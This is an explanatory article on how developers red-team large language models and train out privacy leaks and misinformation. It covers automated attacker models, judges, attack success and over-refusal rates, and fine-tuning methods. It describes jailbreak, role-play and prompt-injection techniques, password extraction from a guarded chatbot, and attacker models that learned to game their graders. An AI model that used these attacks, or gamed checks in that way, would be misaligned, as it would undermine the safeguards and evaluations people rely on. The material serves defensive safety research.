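# The attack-defence-evaluation cycle: hardening large models against privacy leaks and misinformation

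## What the cycle is and which harms it addresses

Large language models are programs trained on enormous collections of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Developers don't want a model to reveal other people's personal details or present false claims as fact. They can't list in advance everything it might write, or reliably find these faults by inspecting its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so they look for the faults by trial. In the attack-defence-evaluation cycle, developers attack their own model, collect the attacks that worked, train the model on those failures and attack it again. Each pass through the cycle, which turns one version of the model into the next, is called a round.

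The attacking half of the cycle is called red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), and used it to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in an email or web page to divert a model that reads it. Microsoft calls its version of the procedure a "break-fix" cycle.

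### One round

The target model is the model under attack. We write it as $M_t$ after $t$ rounds, so $M_0$ is the model before any hardening. Each round runs as follows.

1. Testers run a set of attacks, $A_t$, against $M_t$. An attack can be a single question, a long conversation or a doctored document. People write some attacks. An attacker model, meaning a language model prompted or trained to find inputs that make the target fail, writes others.
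2. A judge marks each response 1 if it counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. The attacks marked 1, together with the responses they drew, make up the failures, $F_t$.
3. Developers change the model so that it stops failing in these ways. Usually they do this by defensive fine-tuning, which is further training on attacks paired with the responses the model should have given. The result is $M_{t+1}$.
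4. Testers attack $M_{t+1}$, and also send it harmless requests to see whether it still answers them.

With $J$ for the judge and $M_t(a)$ for the response to attack $a$, the middle two steps are

$$F_t = \{(a, M_t(a)) : a \in A_t,\ J(a, M_t(a)) = 1\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(M_t, F_t).$$

This notation does not guarantee that $M_{t+1}$ is better than $M_t$. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole loop and adds an acceptance test at the end. A new version replaces the old one only if attacks succeed against it less often and its answers to harmless requests and ability to follow instructions stay within a set tolerance of $M_0$. Measuring losses against $M_0$ rather than the previous version keeps small losses in each round from adding up to a large one. The loop stops when no candidate passes, which happened after one to three successful rounds for each of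 the four models tested.

The attacks also carry a subscript because testers have to gather them again for each new version. Training that fixes one weakness can introduce another. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which uses the same loop, cites finding failures caused by earlier updates as a benefit of attacking every new version from scratch.

### Two rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as having produced a failure:

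$$\mathrm{ASR}(M, A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} J(a, M(a)).$$

Most of the difficulty lies in the judge, $J$. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey, points out that published studies agree on the formula but use different judges. Some only search the response for stock apologies, while others ask a language model for a verdict. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on identical outputs. For 520 responses from one of Meta's Llama 3 models, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%.

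*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate as a sample-based estimate of the probability that a specified kind of attack succeeds by a specified standard. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable probabilities and each estimate is accurate. A team breaks the first condition if it allows its testers one try per attack before training and ten tries afterwards, and the second if its judge mistakes refusals for failures.

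The rate also doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Testers who adapt their attacks concentrate on weaknesses they have already found, so, as *CART* (2026) cautions, the failures they find can't be used to estimate how common failures are in deployment.

The other rate guards against an easy way of cheating. A model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and nobody would want it. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one; Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. For a set $H$ of harmless requests, with $R$ equal to 1 when the model declines and 0 otherwise,

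$$\mathrm{ORR}(M, H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} R(M(h)).$$

This sum also depends on which responses the function inside it counts as refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal when its opening resembles a stock refusal phrase, whatever follows. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also counts partial refusals, where the model answers some of the question and withholds the rest.

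Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests ($r = -0.032$), so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests in one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

That comparison is between different models, though, so it does not show that a developer can lower one model's attack success rate without a trade-off. *ARES* (2026) suggests that there is one. After one repair, the rate at which testing found failures fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The remaining failures often involved ambiguous requests, and the researchers judged that training them away would sharply increase over-refusal.

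### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs an assistant with access to its customer records. The assistant should tell customers only about their own accounts, so the judge marks a response as a failure if it contains another customer's data. Testers try 400 attacks, the developers train the assistant on the failures, and the testers then repeat those attacks and try 400 new ones.

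| Invented test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks on the original 400 attacks | 60 (15%) | 4 (1%) |
| Leaks on 400 new attacks | not run | 36 (9%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 6% |

If the company published only the top row, it could claim to have removed 93% of its leaks. That row does show that the training had an effect, but the model has now seen the attacks that worked, along with the right response to each, and it may have learned little more than to recognise their wording. The new attacks are held-out attacks, which testers keep out of training and use only for testing. The model's leak rate against them is nine times its rate against the old attacks, and only 40% lower than the original 15%.

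Even that figure depends on the new attacks being as difficult as the old ones, which they may not be. The company should also run the new attacks on the old model to fill in the empty cell. With 400 attempts, chance alone makes the 9% uncertain by about three percentage points either way. An adaptive attack, designed against this particular defence, may succeed more often than either set.

The bottom row shows that the assistant now refuses more harmless requests. If customers send 10,000 of these a day, it refuses 600, up from 200. Whether the drop in leaks justifies the extra refusals depends on what the records contain and on what a refused customer can do instead. The company needs all three rows to make that judgement.

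Real results can follow the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues put Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model, through two rounds. The success rate of attacks of a familiar kind fell from 85.15% to 2.60%. Against a multi-turn method absent from its training, the rate fell from 100% to 27.67%, so more than a quarter of those attacks still worked. The share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 96.0% to 93.2%. That loss does not always occur. A Qwen model that went through the same procedure answered 98.8% of harmless requests, up from 96.0%.

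### Kinds of leak and kinds of falsehood

The invented assistant leaks information that the company gives it during use. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such information, which sits in databases, search indexes and web pages, from information stored in the model's parameters. The distinction determines which defences can work. Cleaning the training data would not help the company, because its customer records were never in it.

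Cleaning the training data helps with memorisation. Models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it, so if that text included someone's phone number, a stranger may be able to extract it. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 papers, lists two attacks that exploit memorisation. Data extraction recovers the training data. Membership inference only establishes whether a particular record was in the training set, but even that can reveal something private if the set came from, say, a clinic.

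A model can also infer a fact that no document states. It may work out which city a writer lives in from a few posts that mention a tram line, a local dish and the date of a school holiday. There is no record of the fact to delete or lock away, and a judge has to know the truth about the person to tell a disclosure from a wrong guess.

False claims also reach the reader in different ways. A model may write them on request, as when someone orders a fake news story. It may repeat them from a web page it has retrieved, or agree with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy). Or it may invent them (hallucination), as when a user asks a sincere question and the model cites a court case that never took place.

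The right response differs in each case, which complicates the cycle. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for fake news. But refusal is a poor response to a user who has a fact wrong and needs a correction, and a worse one to a sincere question that the model could have answered accurately. An attack success rate that counts every refusal as a successful defence therefore suits only falsehoods written on request. A model can also invent facts without an attacker prompting it to.

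Misinformation is also hard for automated judges to assess. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, a model answered one request for fake news with an absurd tale about pirates. Two of the judges flagged it for violence, and two others let it pass as parody. One widely used classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the human annotator had counted as failures, and 14 of those 16 were answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation. Such a gap distorts the reported rate and also keeps the missed failures out of $F_t$, so the next version of the model is not trained on them.

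### Where the cycle came from

Verma and colleagues trace red teams to American military exercises of the 1960s, which simulated Soviet threats. The red team played the adversary, and a blue team defended the system and closed the gaps. The practice later spread to computer security. In 2016 security researchers called a scheme for writing secure programs "build it, break it, fix it", and a year later language researchers adopted the building and breaking steps.

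Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, added a fixing step and repeated the sequence. They tested a classifier that sorts messages into offensive and safe. Paid online workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier passed as safe, scoring up to five points per session. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them and had the workers attack it again, for three rounds in all. The average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 to 1.6. By then the workers had largely stopped swearing and were using negation, figures of speech and insults that require some knowledge of the world.

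To check that this was more than the effect of extra data, Dinan and colleagues trained another classifier on the same number of offensive messages, written by workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. On the adversarial test messages, that classifier scored 41.8 on F1, a scale up to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, and the hardened classifier scored 67.6.

Two of their results foreshadow problems that appeared much later. When the workers could place a message inside a conversation, so that an innocent remark became a cruel reply, their average score rose again to 2.89. On the ordinary Wikipedia comments the project had started from, the share of the classifier's alarms that were correct fell from 85% to 71%, an early form of over-refusal.

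Anthropic applied the method to text-generating models on a much larger scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices, used it to build safer versions, and had the workers attack those too. In the notation above, this is a single round with a re-test. Models trained with reinforcement learning against the score were harder to attack at larger sizes. Models that generated 16 replies and offered only the best-scoring ones were the hardest to attack at any size, but they tended to resist attacks by giving evasive replies.

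The researchers found 916 attacks that sought personal information and a small cluster that sought misinformation by subtle means. Some of the addresses the model gave out were invented, so counting every address as a leak would have overstated the number of leaks. Raters generally agreed poorly on what counted as success. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

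The attacks were less varied than you might expect from their number. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80% of them, and some workers filled in the same template repeatedly. The published collection also lacked a successful type of attack that Anthropic's staff already knew about, which was to ask the model to play a malevolent character.

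## How attacks are found

A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, and it answers most of them harmlessly, so testers have to search for the ones that make it fail. A search starts from a goal, $g$, such as getting the invented assistant to reveal another customer's address. It needs a way of proposing inputs, a judge, and some route by which the judge's verdicts influence the next proposal. With $\pi$ for the proposer and $h_k$ for the record of the first $k$ attempts,

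$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = h_{k-1} \cup \{(a_k,\ M_t(a_k),\ J(a_k, M_t(a_k)))\}.$$

The proposer chooses an attack based on the goal and the record of earlier attempts, the target model answers, and the attempt and its verdict are added to the record. The target model does not change during this process. A prepared list of test questions does not use the record, a human tester remembers it, and training an attacker model stores it in that attacker's parameters.

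### People and their tools

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company sets up a red-teaming campaign with outside experts. Staff first identify the risks the model is likely to raise and recruit testers with relevant knowledge, such as speakers of particular languages or specialists in regional politics. They then choose which version of the model to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not whether the safeguards will work. Staff give testers instructions and an interface, and after testing they decide whether each reported response breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. They turn the better examples into automated tests for later models.

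Because that decision comes after the search, a person can report a failure that nobody had defined in advance. But human testing is slow, and OpenAI expects it to get harder, since judging a more capable model's answers takes more expertise. Untrained people can also be poor attackers. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human participant got a reply that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.5.

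Software can automate the repetitive work of finding attacks. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's open-source toolkit, which has six components. Datasets hold stock prompts, and converters rewrite them, for example by translating them or turning them into audio. Targets send the converted prompts to the system under test, and scorers judge the replies. Memory stores every exchange, including the prompt before and after conversion. An orchestrator connects the other five components and can use an attacker model to write each new message based on the previous reply.

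Microsoft's red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations by 2024. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated it on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o as the attacker, the toolkit extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4. The game favours this kind of attack because the attacker kept a history of the conversation while the chatbot did not retain earlier messages, and because a judge can easily check whether a reply contains a password.

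### Attacker models that only follow a prompt

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a model instead of people to write attacks. The researchers had DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model attack a chatbot built on the same model, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. The attacking model wrote its questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. Only 3.7% of its 500,000 questions drew an offensive reply, but questions were so easy to generate that this still gave the researchers 18,444 failures.

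They also reused successful questions without any training, by putting five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples. They chose each question with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and $T = 0.1$. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.1. This raised the share of offensive replies while keeping the questions about as varied as before.

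The prompted attacker's questions exposed different weaknesses from those that people had found. In a comparison set written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of the attacker's, so most of the attacker's successes came from questions that an ordinary user might ask.

Sampling prompts in bulk still works well, although newer attackers are much stronger. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) generates 1,000 proposals for each of 200 harmful behaviours, tests them on smaller open models and sends the best 30 to the real target. With the number of attacker queries held equal, bulk sampling succeeded on 92% of the behaviours against Claude 3.5, compared with 28% for PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt.

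These rates count a behaviour as a success if any one of the 30 prompts works, so they are not success rates per attempt. They also do not carry over to later systems. Attacks on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting succeeded for 23% of the behaviours. Success also depends heavily on the attacking model. When Hu and colleagues replaced Google's Gemma 3 with the older Vicuna as the attacker, success against Claude 3.5 fell from 96% to 30.5%. A developer who tests with a weak attacker can therefore easily overestimate the target's safety.

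### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each output and adjusts its parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker according to how offensive the classifier rated the chatbot's reply. The trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible had worked well, so training led the attacker to repeat that question.

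The reward itself leads to this. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the attacker produces attack $a$, and $R(a)$ is the reward, training maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,R(a).$$

This is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight falls on the best-scoring attack. Giving weight to a second attack that works almost as well lowers the average. The average does not depend on whether two attacks resemble each other.

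Perez and colleagues tried to limit the effect by penalising the attacker for moving away from $p_0$, its behaviour at the start of this training. The penalty has weight $\alpha$ and the reward has weight $1-\alpha$. An idealised learner would then settle on

$$p^*(a) \propto p_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,R(a)\right).$$

One extra point of reward makes an attack about 4.5 times as likely when $\alpha = 0.4$ and about ten times as likely when $\alpha = 0.3$. The "invisible" attacker came from the weaker penalty, 0.3. At 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of the human adversaries. The penalty can therefore slow the collapse, but it does so by limiting everything the attacker learns, including new tricks.

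Repetition does more harm in the hardening cycle than in a one-off test. If most of the failures in $F_t$ are questions about invisibility, defensive fine-tuning mostly teaches the target to answer questions about invisibility.

### Paying for difference

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy developed at OpenAI, which later trained the attacker in *GPT-Red*. The method separates choosing an attack's goal from working out how to achieve it. A language model first writes a large and varied list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewording earlier human attacks. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question about the reply. For example, if the goal is to plant an instruction that makes an assistant urge daily exercise when the user asked about something else, the question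 is whether the reply urges daily exercise. A second model answers the question, and its probability of "yes" is the rule-based reward.

Prompt injection needs a separate test for each attacker's goal because no general classifier could recognise success. For example, an injected instruction might make a model advise someone to exercise, which would be a good answer to a different user.

The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal. From the second attempt on, it sees its earlier attacks and earns more for departing from them. To measure the difference, the researchers convert each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts have similar lists. Since all attempts at one goal share a subject, they subtract the part of the embedding that represents the goals and compare what remains, $\phi_{\text{style}}$:

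$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{j<k}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(a_j),\ \phi_{\text{style}}(a_k)\big).$$

The maximum picks out the most similar earlier attack, so an attempt that copies any one of them scores badly however much it differs from the rest. The full reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for its goal, and $R_{\text{div}}$ applies to later attempts. $R_{\text{length}}$ was included because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look original by padding them with arbitrary text. The terms are multiplied, so high scores on some can't make up for a low score on another, and both a novel attack that fails and a successful copy earn very little reward.

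Beutel and colleagues tested this against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives their results for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to break its safety rules. A diversity score of 0 means the attacks are all alike, and higher scores mean they are more varied.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
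| Trained on the full reward | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

For prompt injection the full reward raised success from 0.02 to 0.35, and overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20.

However, the jailbreak success rate counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.5, regardless of the attack's goal. The attackers trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time when judged by the goal-specific questions. Their success reward was the average of the moderation score and the rule-based score, and they learned largely to raise the moderation score because it was easier to increase. This did not happen in the prompt-injection test, which used only the rule-based score.

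### Covering more than the easy categories

An attacker can vary its style but still target only one or two kinds of harm. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) reports that trained attackers tended to abandon topics where they rarely succeeded and switch to easier ones.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made breadth a condition of the search:

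$$\max_A \sum_{a \in A}\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j V_j(a, M(a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A| \le N,\ \ D(A) \ge \delta,\ \ C(A) \ge \gamma.$$

Here $V_j$ scores how badly a response fails in category $j$, and $w_j$ is that category's weight. $D$ measures how varied the attacks are. $C$ is the share of the six categories in which at least one attack passes a threshold. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the set must cover at least five of them. The program starts from selected examples in every category, has a language model alter them, and keeps the versions that score higher or add something new.

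The main target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities. Three human experts with the same query budget found 12, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker, found 23. When Wei and colleagues removed the coverage condition, the program still found 44 vulnerabilities, but all in two categories. Without the diversity condition, it found 39 in four categories. Only six of those were of a previously undocumented kind, compared with 12 for the full method.

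The coverage result is more persuasive than the ratio of 3.9, which rests on small counts for one main model and depends on when two similar failures count as separate vulnerabilities. Matching people with a program by working hours instead of query budget could also give a different ratio.

In one part of their study, Hu and colleagues measured the trade-offs of searching for a wide range of attacks. The attacker receives one of 14 written policies, such as a ban on revealing private information, and generates its own attacks to make the target break it. An attack succeeds only if all five sampled replies are unsafe, and a policy counts as covered if more than 10% of attacks on it succeed. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics in up to 1,000 successful attacks per policy. The researchers then trained the attacker on pairs of successful and unsuccessful attacks.

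| Attacker, against Llama 3.1 8B | Policies covered | Average success rate | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 |
| Trained on a random sample of pairs | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained after removing near-duplicates | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346 |

Ordinary training more than doubled the success rate and slightly narrowed the range of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics, but lowered the success rate by 3.7 points and the number of policies covered by one. The paper calls its method Pareto optimal, meaning no measure could improve without another getting worse. The experiments show only that one trained attacker beat the prompted attacker on every measure.

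The trained attacker still covered a wide range of topics after the target changed. In each of two rounds, the target trained on the attacks found, and the attacker then retrained on the new target. Over the two rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, but the number of topics stayed above 300. For an attacker that was only prompted, the success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7% and the number of topics from 196 to 165.

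### Wrong verdicts in the attack set

All of these searches trust their judge, whose errors go straight into $F_t$. The comparison by Wan and colleagues makes it possible to work out how many. Their annotator found 48 failures among 1,040 responses. Four of the automated judges would have produced these sets:

| Judge | Responses flagged | Of these, real failures | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
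| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 (60%) | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 (69%) | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 (82%) | 21 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 58 | 13 (22%) | 35 |

These figures assume that one annotator is correct, an assumption Wan and colleagues are careful to avoid. Even so, if a developer trained on everything OpenAI's tool flagged, most of the training examples would be false alarms. On the Llama 3 model, the tool raised 34 false alarms, 32 of them on refusals, mainly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

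Reinforcement learning makes grading errors more frequent because it trains the attacker to repeat whatever earns a reward. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker could succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming*, the attacker asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, the target replied politely that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier gave the reply a 0.9871 probability of being toxic. Training the target on such cases does not make it safer and may teach it to refuse questions about cats.

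Language models acting as judges don't reliably solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked them against 6,442 human-verified samples from a range of attacks, target models and types of harm. On average they did only slightly better than chance, and they inflated attack success rates. The judge in *SIRAJ* (2025) did much better, agreeing with human labels on 94 of 100 cases in which an AI agent carried out a task. But that sample is small and covers only one setting, and simple agreement is a lenient test when failures are rare. In the data from Wan and colleagues, a judge that passed every response would have agreed with the annotator 95% of the time.

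Perez and colleagues recommend treating the classifier's flags as candidates and having people or other classifiers confirm them. This check removes false alarms but doesn't recover missed failures, which they consider the worse error. Lowering the classifier's threshold finds more of those failures but leaves more candidates to check.

### Harms that nobody listed

Even a perfect judge would find only the categories of harm that researchers specify. Most researchers take these categories from earlier work. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 53 reused an existing set and four proposed their own.

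The 14 policies that Hu and colleagues used come from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They cover privacy but have no general category for misinformation. False statements violate a policy if they are likely to damage a living person's reputation or if they misdescribe how an election works. An invented historical event would normally break none of the policies, so the attacker would get no credit for making the target assert one. The six categories in the GPT-OSS-20B study also leave out misinformation. Even with full coverage of either list, a developer would therefore learn almost nothing about how readily the model spreads falsehoods.

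Wei and colleagues count seven vulnerabilities as "data exfiltration", but their definition includes realistic personal details that the model made up. The count may therefore overstate the number of leaks. Ganguli and colleagues had the same problem with invented addresses.

Perez and colleagues found a different kind of failure by changing the target of their search. They first searched for offensive language from a chatbot. When they aimed the questions at contact details instead, the same chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own. Those replies could easily have passed a test for offensiveness.

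Adding misinformation to the list takes more work because the judge needs to know what is true. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. Building attacks from published fact-checks avoids some of this difficulty, since each attack comes with its correction, but it limits the search to falsehoods that someone has already checked.

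## How discovered failures are trained out of a model

Before developers can train on the failures in $F_t$, they need a better response to each attack and a way to make the model prefer it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of public red-teaming exercises, found that developers' attempts to fix the problems were often vague or unspecified. Microsoft's reports on its Phi models and the work on ReSI describe the fixes in more detail.

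### Writing a better response

In a better response, the invented company assistant declines to give out another customer's address and offers to help with the caller's own account. Developers can write such responses by hand or have a stronger model write them. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe how they had GPT-4 rewrite responses in public collections of safety examples, then built their own examples for specific risks that Microsoft's red team had reported.

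Invented facts are harder to correct because the right response depends on what the model knows. Phi-4, a later Microsoft model, almost never admitted ignorance until its developers trained it to. If someone asked who the 297th-ranked tennis player was, it made up a plausible answer. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the developers built the training examples:

1. They put each of a set of trivia questions to the model several times, to estimate how often it answered correctly.
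2. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each question and an admission of ignorance. It also altered the question so that nobody could answer it, for instance by swapping a famous aviator's name for a made-up one, and wrote an admission for that version too.
3. Where the model was usually right, the developers trained it on the correct answer. Where it was usually wrong, and for every unanswerable question, they trained it on the admission.

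As training went on, Phi-4 attempted fewer of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that it rarely gets right. Its score fell slightly, partly because of how the test is graded. In the developers' illustration, a model that always guesses gets 6% of the questions right and 94% wrong. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong, and declines the rest. Its score drops from 6 to 5.6, although it would mislead users far less often. It would also give them half as many correct answers. After this training, Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible but made-up name.

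### Training on the response

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the better response. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to input $x$, and let $y^+$ be the response developers want. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \log p_\theta\big(y^+_k \mid x,\ y^+_{<k}\big)\Big],$$

where $y^+_k$ is the $k$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $y^+_{<k}$ is everything before it. At each position, the model becomes more likely to write the next token of the desired response. The loss doesn't use the bad response at all, so developers throw away part of what the attack revealed.

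Preference optimisation uses both responses. Anthropic's 2022 study did this through a separate scoring model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no scoring model. It trains directly on pairs, with $y^-$ for the response to avoid:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

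Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first fraction measures how much more likely the good response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the bad response. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second.

In one pair from the company assistant, $y^-$ gives out the address and $y^+$ declines to. Both fractions equal 1 at the start, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training makes the good response ten times as likely and the leak a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ would lower it further for the same change, so the model would not have to move as far from its starting point. Pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect, so training concentrates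 on the others.

The loss depends only on the gap between the likelihoods of the good and bad responses, so it can fall while the good response becomes less likely, as long as the bad one becomes less likely faster. The model may then write a response that is neither of the two, which is one reason to attack it again instead of relying on the loss.

To train Phi-4 not to invent facts, its developers built two kinds of preference pair. They marked a correct answer as better than an admission of ignorance if the model sometimes answered the question correctly, and the admission as better than a wrong answer if it sometimes answered wrongly. Questions with mixed results produced both kinds of pair. Together, these rank a correct answer first, an admission of ignorance second and a wrong answer last, which a plain instruction to refuse could not do.

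They used only the first five tokens of each response in these pairs. They argue that the useful signal comes from the point where two responses diverge, and that comparing the probabilities of later tokens means little.

### Keeping the model from forgetting

The same parameters support many kinds of behaviour, so training that repairs one can spoil another. *Safin-1.5* includes an example involving unlearning, which changes a model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The researchers used it to lower a model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 82.6% to 56.9%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of standard training material, and the score rose back to 81.7%, undoing nearly all of the repair without any attack on the model.

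In a second version, the researchers moved the hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the network and deleted those parts before release. The score rose from 36.2% to 40.8% after the same fine-tuning. However, the model's general knowledge score was about two points below the original model's. These tests measured stored knowledge, but later training can also undo refusals.

Developers more commonly guard against forgetting by controlling what goes into the training data. They mix new safety examples with replay, meaning examples from earlier rounds, and with ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. If the three make up shares $\lambda_{\text{new}}$, $\lambda_{\text{replay}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{general}}$ of the examples, training on average minimises

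$$L = \lambda_{\text{new}}L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_{\text{replay}}L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda_{\text{general}}L_{\text{general}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}}+\lambda_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_{\text{general}}=1.$$

A change that helps with the new attacks but damages the old repairs now raises the second term. For the third round of ReSI on a DeepSeek model, Zheng and colleagues used 8,400 examples, of which 60% were new safety examples, 20% were replay and 20% were general tasks. These shares vary widely. In Phi-4's second round of DPO, only about 5% of roughly 842,000 pairs concerned safety or questions the model couldn't answer.

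Replay is a sensible precaution, but the ReSI runs don't establish how much it contributes. Qwen's two rounds used neither replay nor general tasks, yet by the end no attacks succeeded against the model on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests that the researchers kept out of training.

The training mixture also needs harmless requests that look like attacks. If attackers wrap harmful requests in fiction and the model is trained only on refusals of these requests, it can learn to refuse requests for fiction in general. To counter this, a method called A3 pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form and a proper answer to it. The third DeepSeek round used 4,339 harmless examples and 2,381 harmful ones.

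### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft released the first Phi-3 models in April 2024. They were small by the standards of the time, with between 3.8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Haider and colleagues describe five stages, which they repeated several times:

1. The training team assembled safety examples from public collections and from the red team's findings.
2. It trained the model on them by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, mixing the safety examples with its usual material in both.
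3. It ran automated tests on several versions and chose candidates for release.
4. A separate red team attacked the candidates.
5. Staff identified weaknesses from both sets of results, and these shaped the next round's examples.

The red team worked independently of the people who trained the models. It chose categories of harm from Microsoft's standard instead of the training data, so it could look for problems that the training had never covered. Its testers imitated users who asked for harmful content directly and users who tried known jailbreaks or disguised the request, in both single messages and longer conversations. The team automated much of this with PyRIT, checked the automated scores by hand and corrected mistakes.

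Haider and colleagues ran the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds, and harmful output fell by 75% on average. Part of this large improvement may be specific to those attacks, because results on the same test had guided the training. The comparison also covers only the start and the finish. Haider and colleagues say that repeating the process dealt with many more risks than a single fine-tuning run usually can, but they give no figures for a single run on the same amount of data.

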